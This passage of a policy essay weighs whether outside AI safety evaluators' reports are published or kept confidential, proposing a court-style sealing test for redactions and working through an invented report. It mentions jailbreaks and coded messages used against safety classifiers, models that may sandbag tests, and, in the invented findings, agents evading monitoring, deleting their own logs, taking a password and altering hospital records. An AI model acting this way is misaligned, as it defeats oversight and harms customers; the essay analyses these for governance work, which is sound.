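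This puts Cotra at odds with OpenAI and Apollo Research, which want embedded evaluators to check a developer's specific safety claims. Cotra thinks that companies' current claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, developing their own hypotheses about the risks and looking for evidence to test them. Other researchers would have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

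Cotra expects other AI companies to benefit too. For legal and social reasons, competitors find it hard to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. These documents rarely contain enough detail for one company to copy another's methods. Better evidence would also help scientists outside the industry take part in setting safety standards. These scientists have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees, so they might put more weight on safety. If evaluators had to show their evidence, other scientists could notice when an evaluator had been careless or too friendly to a company.

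Most of this argument rests on reasoning and Cotra's conversations with researchers at AI companies. The best example, which concerns the last point, is METR's Hugging Face report. It explained METR's methods, so critics could object to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. Cotra admits METR did not publish its prompts or code, but says a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as Cotra can. That seems too generous, because the investigators saw much more of the agents' raw reasoning than OpenAI let them quote.

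The Belfer study does not refute Cotra's argument, because other developers could learn from published evidence even if the company METR examined did nothing. But the argument applies less well to some other evaluations. Detailed evidence about biological weapons could itself be dangerous, and an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without publishing all the data from it.

### The case for confidential review

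Brundage and colleagues prefer that auditors examine confidential details in private and publish conclusions that other people can rely on, partly because interpreting those details takes expertise. But they also say that auditors need meaningful safety standards to check companies against, and Cotra doubts that anyone can write good ones for loss of control yet.

Confidentiality could also help evaluators learn more. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to reveal things in informal conversations that they would not put in writing, including concerns they have not raised with management. The researchers also warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where evaluators can't observe them. If an engineer mentions a near miss and then reads about it in a public report, other engineers may say nothing. Managers who fear bad publicity may also admit fewer evaluators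 or show them less. Insisting on publishing a minor problem could therefore keep an evaluator from discovering a much more serious one.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as test questions that a developer could use in training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary systems depends on privacy for both sides.

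Some evidence suggests that confidential testing leads to fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues report that the testers got past the classifiers with coded messages and with jailbreaks that worked across many requests, and that the companies used these results to strengthen their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also report that developers fixed safety problems that government testers had found before release.

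However, the public knows about the classifier fixes because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to describe them. If a company had dismissed a private warning, outsiders would probably never have heard about it. These examples also don't show that testers who were free to publish would have received less access. METR got access to four companies' internal models while keeping the right to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI care about publication terms, as the October talks described by Reuters showed. But both later agreed to let embedded evaluators publish at least some of their findings. The prospect of a public report therefore did not stop the companies from granting access, though it may have limited what they were willing to show the evaluators.

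### Lessons from aviation and financial auditing

Aviation has much longer experience with confidential reporting than the AI industry. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing their accounts, so readers can learn about a danger without learning who reported it. AI evaluators could similarly leave out an employee's name and still publish what the employee revealed, although colleagues on a small team might guess who it was.

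It's hard to know how much confidential reporting has contributed to aviation's strong safety record, since Brundage and colleagues also credit advance approval of aircraft designs, mandatory incident reporting and, in some cases, criminal liability. They conclude that people who report safety problems need protection from retaliation, and that near misses are often signs of worse failures to come. The second lesson matters for AI reports because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a developer might press an evaluator to leave out a near miss. Brundage and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting companies certify their own products.

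Financial auditing shows that outsiders can review highly sensitive records and publish useful conclusions, but also that private review can fail. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators could face the same financial pressure.

### Misleading scores

Published test scores can mislead readers in either direction. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI models quickly reached very high scores on all publicly described tests of biological risk. Even tests designed to measure practical laboratory skills leave out many difficulties of real work, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could help an amateur make a weapon.

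A low score can be falsely reassuring. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. These tests may reveal little about what a model could do as an agent with tools and several hours to work. Brundage and colleagues also warn that test material can end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score, and that future models may deliberately perform badly.

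These are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but not to hide the results. Misleading scores are often a reason to publish more, because readers need to know what a test measured and how much access the evaluator had. Epoch AI found that most other biological risk evaluations were too opaque for outsiders to tell what they measured.

### Which claims have data behind them

Researchers have measured what companies publish much better than they have measured what publication does.

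| Claim | Evidence so far | What could test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Companies rarely document a fix for a serious published finding | Data from the Belfer Center's 179 findings | A second count by other researchers |
| Publication makes companies fix more problems | Mostly reasoning, with software flaws as a partial comparison | A comparison of public and private findings |
| Public reporting on safety tests is patchy | Data on system cards and Chinese models, plus expert reviews | Yearly counts that could reveal a trend |
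| Open evidence helps other developers and scientists | Reasoning and Cotra's experience | A study of which safeguards companies copied from rivals' reports |
| Confidentiality leads to franker staff and wider access | Reasoning, with limited support from other industries | A comparison of evaluations with different publication terms |
| Confidential testing can lead to fixes | Several examples from government tests | A count of private findings and what companies did about them |
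| Published scores can mislead | Evidence that models have outgrown public tests | Checks of test scores against performance on real tasks |

Evaluators could supply some of the missing data. METR or the UK institute could publish how many serious problems it had privately reported to developers, how many the developers had fixed, and how long the fixes took, without describing the problems. It might have to combine several companies' figures to avoid revealing which company had a particular problem.

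## Applying the sealing test to an AI evaluation report

Under the American sealing test, a court can seal material only to prevent a specific harm that outweighs the public's interest, and it must seal no more than necessary. A law or contract could make AI developers meet the same test before they remove anything from an outside evaluator's report. But courts presume that a document is open because it was filed with them. Developers don't file evaluations in court, so a disclosure rule needs something else to trigger that presumption.

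### What would make a report presumptively public

Courts open filed documents to the public because a judge may rely on them. The closest equivalent in AI to a judge's ruling is a developer's decision to release a model. If managers had an evaluator's report when they made that decision, the people it affects have a good reason to want to read the report.

Unlike judges, though, company managers are not public officials. Carmakers, for example, don't have to publish the engineering reports behind each new car. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that private companies whose AI systems make important decisions about people are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. The paper mostly discusses systems that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Its argument seems at least as strong for the release of a model that could help someone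 make a weapon, but it is weaker for a minor product update.

The rule should cover every final report that the developer had received when it made its decision, not only those it "relied on". Under the narrower wording, a company could say that it had read a damning report and given it no weight. Chrysler tried a similar argument to keep its documents sealed, and lost. The rule should also cover decisions to start using a model inside the company, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. Drafts, raw logs and interview notes could stay confidential by default, like the documents that parties exchange before a trial.

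A second possible trigger for disclosure is a developer's public citation of an evaluation. A developer that tells customers an outside group found no serious problems should not be able to withhold the group's statement that it had only three days. This trigger is easy to apply because anyone can see the citation. But a developer with one good report and one bad one would cite the good one, and some developers might stop mentioning evaluators at all. The trigger would work better as a backup, with a citation of any outside evaluation of a model requiring disclosure of all the final reports on that model.

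The third option, a legally required filing, looks most like a court filing and leaves a dated copy with an official. But the same law may keep the filing secret, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes of California's incident reports. Martinez (2025) notes that developers often use third parties' proprietary information under NDAs, while SB 53 lets them redact only the documents they publish. A developer could therefore also have to give the state a full account of something it had promised a supplier to keep secret, unless the law said that a required filing does not breach an NDA.

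The first trigger is the best of the three if it covers every report the developer had received, because it then reaches unfavorable reports and unreleased models. But outsiders may not know which reports the developer had. To help with this, on the day of each decision the developer could send a regulator a short list of the outside reports it had received, with the evaluators' names and the dates.

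### What would count as harm

Once the presumption applied, the developer would have to justify each cut, and existing law offers some guidance on which harms should count. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the edge it gives its owner over competitors. The Court distinguished losing that edge from losing sales because disclosure revealed a product's harmful side effects and customers valued it less. In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, Morten (2023) draws on this passage to argue that trade secret law was never meant to prevent the second kind of loss. By that reasoning, the risk that a hospital might cancel its contract after reading a report does not give the developer a trade secret claim.

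The developer would also have to be specific. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, with no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued, arguing that the law would destroy its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law, partly because xAI had described those secrets in "generalized, abstract" terms, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The judge let xAI continue its case, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

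Hattingh (2026) had explained two months earlier, in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, why a claim like xAI's is difficult. A company can more easily show that a recipe is a trade secret than that a general description is one, because a competitor can copy the recipe. Likewise, the exact formula for scoring a model's answers in training may well be a trade secret, but the fact that the formula rewarded lying probably isn't.

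### An invented report with eight findings

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator spends six weeks inside a California developer and delivers its final report on March 1, 2027. The developer releases the model two weeks later, and the report comes out the same day. It contains eight findings:

1. With its refusals switched off, the model answered 70% of the questions on a test of practical virology, more than most specialists could.
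2. Agents could avoid the company's monitoring by changing one setting. The developer has fixed this.
3. Agents can still delete parts of their own activity logs. The developer expects a repair to take two months.
4. One set of training tasks rewarded the model for concealing its mistakes. The report includes the scoring formula.
5. In January, an agent obtained a password for a live customer system. An engineer happened to notice before the agent used it.
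6. An agent altered patient records at a hospital that uses the developer's product. The report quotes the logs.
7. The developer refused to show the evaluator any training records from before November.
8. Six people review the alerts from the monitoring system. The evaluator thinks the job needs at least three times as many.

The table shows how the sealing test might apply. On each review date, the developer would have to publish the withheld text or again justify withholding it.

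| Finding | Harm the developer claims | Proof it would need | Narrowest cut | Result | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology score | Attackers learn which model to use, and rivals learn what it can do | An expert's account of how the score itself helps either group | The test questions and the model's answers | The score and a description of the test come out | March 2028, then yearly |
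| Repaired weakness | Attackers could try the same trick elsewhere | Evidence that another system still has the flaw | The name of the setting | The flaw, its cause and the repair come out | September 2027 |
| Unrepaired weakness | Someone could use the flaw now | A demonstration that the description is enough to exploit it | The method of deleting logs | Readers learn that the flaw exists, how serious it is and when the details are due | May 30, 2027, or the day of the repair |
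| Training method | Rivals could copy it | An engineer's sworn statement of what is secret and what a rival would gain | The formula and the mix of tasks | The effect on the model comes out | March 2028 |
| Near miss | Bad publicity, and staff who stop talking to evaluators | Evidence that readers could identify the engineer | Names and job details | The incident and its cause come out | None for names |
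| Hospital records | A breach of privacy and of the customer's contract | Evidence that readers could identify the hospital or its patients | Names and quoted records | The failure comes out without the hospital's name | When the hospital agrees to be named, and never for patients |
| Limit on access | The developer looks uncooperative | Evidence that the description itself reveals a secret | Probably nothing | The full finding comes out | Not needed |
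| Safety staffing | Lost customers and recruits | Nothing would be enough to hide the judgment itself | Names and personal details | The judgment comes out with the developer's reply | None for names |

All eight findings remain, and readers would have to wait for most of the detail on only one. Transluce's contract with OpenAI could allow much larger cuts.

The developer has some basis for claiming that the virology score is a trade secret. Hattingh (2025) notes in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that even the fact that a developer has achieved some capability could be a trade secret. That claim is much weaker once customers can use the model. They can't test the version without refusals, but the score would still give a rival nothing to copy.

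The test questions are different because a developer could use them to cheat. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure seriously encourages gaming only when four conditions hold: the measure is imperfect, people can change what it measures, the change takes little effort, and it improves the result but not the underlying reality. They had loan and job applicants in mind, but the conditions also apply to a developer, which could easily train its next model to fail those particular questions without making the model less dangerous.

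The developer would have to say who could exploit the unrepaired weakness. Outsiders can't normally reach the company's internal logs, so the developer's own agents are the most likely to exploit it, and they might read the report online. That is a real reason to withhold the method of exploiting it for a while, but agents could learn little from being told that the weakness exists. If the developer missed the May 30 deadline, it could ask for a short extension but would have to show what it had done in the meantime.

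Much of the resistance to publishing the near miss comes from embarrassment, but the concern about candor is reasonable. Removing the engineer's name and job would help, though colleagues might still guess who it was. If the company's lawyers had investigated the incident, legal privilege could protect their memo without making the incident itself secret.

The hospital should decide whether the report names it. Someone other than the developer should ask the hospital, because the developer might prefer silence. The evaluator should also make sure the hospital knows that an agent changed its records.

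The finding about access should be the easiest to publish, because readers need it to judge all the others. For example, the concealment that the evaluator found in training may have begun much earlier than November. Cofone and Strandburg argue that if a company can't produce a reasonable estimate of its system's errors, that failure should raise serious doubts about the system. A refusal to show training records deserves similar suspicion, unless the developer gives a convincing reason.

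The staffing judgment is an opinion and could be wrong, since the evaluator may not know, for example, that the developer has automated half the work. The developer should have a few days before publication to point out factual errors, and it can publish a response afterward. These remedies deal with a mistaken opinion better than redaction would, because readers can compare the two accounts.

### Graded and phased disclosure

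Under the sealing test, each passage is either public or sealed. Scholars of algorithmic secrecy have suggested ways to show some information to a smaller group or release it in stages.

Cofone and Strandburg propose first disclosing facts that give competitors almost nothing, such as how often a system makes mistakes and which groups of people the mistakes affect. If those facts look bad, the company must explain them or, if it can't, disclose more about how the system works. In the invented report, the first stage could include how often the model concealed its mistakes. If the evaluator found concealment in 12% of tasks after the developer had reported 1% in its system card, the developer would need a much better reason to withhold the evidence.

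This approach rewards developers whose models do well by letting them keep more of their methods secret. But it depends on reliable numbers for the first stage. The risk of losing control of a model is still hard to measure, so a reassuring figure could end the inquiry too soon.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy is sometimes the best available choice, for example when a test is easy to cheat on and a better one would cost too much. They are much more skeptical about trade secrets. They argue that a company can often recover its investment without secrecy because it was first to the market or holds a patent. That argument is less convincing for training methods, because a rival could use a patented method inside its own data center, where the patent owner would probably never see it. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that disclosure rules would expose such copying, but only if the rival's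 disclosures were also detailed.

Morten proposes "bounded gardens", in which government agencies could share company secrets with selected people. A researcher would apply for access, explain the planned use and sign an agreement not to use the information commercially or pass it on. The agency could also let researchers search the material without downloading it. Most journalists, academics and consumer groups don't want to compete with the company, so they can use a secret without destroying its commercial value. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't allow this, because an agency must treat a consumer group that requests a record much as it would treat a competitor.

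The US National Institutes of Health already runs a program like this for medical data. According to Morten, it has given hundreds of requesters access, and nobody has reported any misuse. But the program mostly protects patients' privacy, and AI trade secrets would be harder to protect. Many of the people best able to understand a scoring formula may later work for a rival developer. A small panel could still read the formula at the developer's office, accept a cooling-off period before taking such a job, and tell the public whether the formula supports the evaluator's conclusion.

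### No judge to rule on the cuts

In the invented case, somebody has to decide whether the developer's proof is good enough, and if the developer decides, the test is little more than advice. Hattingh (2025) makes this point about state AI bills. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only after someone disputes the claim, so the law in effect treats a redaction as valid when nobody can dispute it.

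An independent reviewer could take the judge's place. Under Hattingh's proposal, the developer would send its redactions and its reasons to the state attorney general. The attorney general could object to a redaction, and the developer could respond or suggest different wording before publishing a revised version. Within minutes, a reviewer could reject an attempt to hide the staffing judgment, but would probably need an engineer's help with the scoring formula.

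Few attorneys general employ such engineers. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would need much of the expertise required to rule on redactions, though they don't propose giving it that job. It could also protect evaluators from pressure, since an evaluator that agreed to improper redactions might lose its accreditation.

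Each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access to frontier models, including accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. Google, which would be subject to such reviews, supported the research, but the findings also draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A reviewer who reads a few disputed pages at the company's office poses far less risk than an evaluator who can query an unreleased model.

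Reviewers can also put their own interests first, as Cofone and Strandburg warn of every intermediary between a company and the public. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer might accept weak arguments, so reviewers should publish a short reason for each decision. To limit delay, the evaluator could publish the undisputed text immediately, as the European Medicines Agency does with drug trial reports.

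### Nobody to argue for disclosure

A reviewer who hears only from the developer will tend to agree with it, much as judges tend to grant unopposed sealing requests. The evaluator may be reluctant to object.

A public log of cuts would let other people object to them. The entry for the scoring formula might read: "We removed two paragraphs on training because a rival could reproduce the method. The conclusions are unaffected. We will review this cut in March 2028." Hattingh notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition the government to challenge a company's secrecy claim. A journalist who read the log could likewise challenge a cut.

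The log also has drawbacks. An entry can give something away, as the word "big" did in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The journalist can also learn very little from the log about whether the developer is right, so they might waste months on a worthless formula or overlook a cut that hides something important.

A public advocate, such as a lawyer or technical expert, would be better placed to choose. The advocate would read the full report in confidence and argue to the reviewer for disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that unions or public interest groups could represent the public, perhaps with a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent. Funding the advocate through a fee on all large developers would make them less dependent on any one company. An advocate might contest trivial cuts to appear diligent. A limit of, for example, five challenges per report would discourage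 that, though it could encourage developers to make more than five unjustified cuts.

### Access that a company can withdraw

A company can't leave a lawsuit because it dislikes the court's secrecy rules, but a developer can stop inviting evaluators, or invite them only when it expects favorable results. Charnock and colleagues warn that this kind of selection can occur when reviews happen at the developer's discretion, and that stricter publication terms can make developers less willing to take part. If the sealing test applied only to voluntary evaluations, the public might get more honest reports, but about fewer companies.

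Mandatory access would remove that choice. Charnock and colleagues point out that American meat producers can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. If frontier developers had to admit evaluators to sell their models, evaluators would not lose access for writing a harsh report.

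A law forcing developers to make these reports public could face a constitutional challenge. Trade secrets can count as property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that publishing data the company had submitted under a promise of secrecy would be a taking. Data Monsanto submitted later, under a law that made no such promise, did not have the same protection. In 2002, a federal appeals court went further and struck down a law on publishing the ingredients of tobacco products. Nobody had explicitly promised the companies secrecy, but the court reasoned that American law had traditionally let them keep the ingredients secret.

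Hattingh concludes that legislators should limit AI trade secrets soon, before developers can say that they invested billions in the expectation of secrecy. The state laws passed since then protect trade secrets without an exception for the public interest, so they may already be creating that expectation. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar, defends mandatory disclosure more broadly. She argues that older cases allow governments to require disclosure as a condition of taking part in a market whenever the information helps explain what a product or service is.

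The xAI lawsuit may show how much of this argument modern courts accept. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The brief in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues in response that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. A law that let evaluators publish their own reports might be easier to defend on this point, because it would not force the developer to speak.

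Even a lawful requirement would have drawbacks. Developers might give mandatory evaluators only what the law required, and employees might say less to them than to evaluators the developer had invited. There are also too few qualified evaluators to put a team inside every developer at once.

### Dangers that a trade secret test misses

A trade secret test is based on what a competitor would gain from disclosure, which is often the wrong criterion for AI. The model's answers on the virology test may have no commercial value, but they could help someone spread a disease.

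Evaluation reports therefore need a separate test for hazards. The developer or the evaluator would have to explain who could misuse a passage, what they could do with it, and why they couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere. A reviewer with security expertise would decide without considering the developer's profits. However, companies could start calling every awkward finding a hazard. The reviewer could guard against this by asking for a version that states the danger without the instructions.

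The opposite problem arises when people need to know a real trade secret to protect themselves. In 1941, according to Morten, the Food and Drug Administration found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. The agency announced the danger and revealed details of Winthrop's secretive manufacturing process, including that machines for two different drugs stood side by side in one room. The scandal led to stricter manufacturing rules for the whole industry. A warning about only the contaminated tablets would have protected Winthrop's customers, but other drug makers would have learned much less from it.

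If the scoring formula in the invented report were common in the industry, and other developers couldn't recognize the problem without seeing the formula, a judge weighing the two interests might still seal it. Hattingh would add a clear exception to the law, so that a developer could not use trade secrecy to redact information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The law could still exempt some items completely, such as model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves.

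That exception would solve the problem of the formula if the concealment could contribute to a catastrophe, but not if it merely made the model less reliable. It would also hurt some developers and help their competitors. Those developers might respond by writing less down or by keeping evaluators away from their most original work. Constitutional challenges are also most likely here, because the state would be publishing a real secret against its owner's wishes. Showing the formula to other developers' safety staff under an NDA would do less damage, though the staff would find it hard to forget what they read.

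### Reports that go out of date

The dispute over Chrysler's documents took years. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A reviewer working at a court's pace would often release a passage after everyone had stopped using the model.

Short deadlines would help. The reviewer could have ten working days to rule on a disputed cut, and the text would become public if the developer had not submitted its reasons by then. Every cut would also expire on its review date unless the developer justified it again. These rules rightly put the burden on the developer, but automatic release would be risky for hazardous information. A clerk's mistake could release instructions for making a weapon, so those cuts should stay in place until the reviewer lifts them.

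Fast deadlines also favor companies with large legal teams. A developer could submit 200 redactions on the first day and leave the reviewer about half an hour for each. Charging a fee for each rejected redaction might reduce the number, although a rich developer could pay the fees and submit just as many.

The findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. The invented report's findings might lapse when the developer changes its monitoring system or gives its agents new tools. A lapsed finding should stay public, clearly labeled as lapsed, because the next model may have the same weakness. Otherwise, a developer could get rid of an unfavorable report by releasing a slightly different model.
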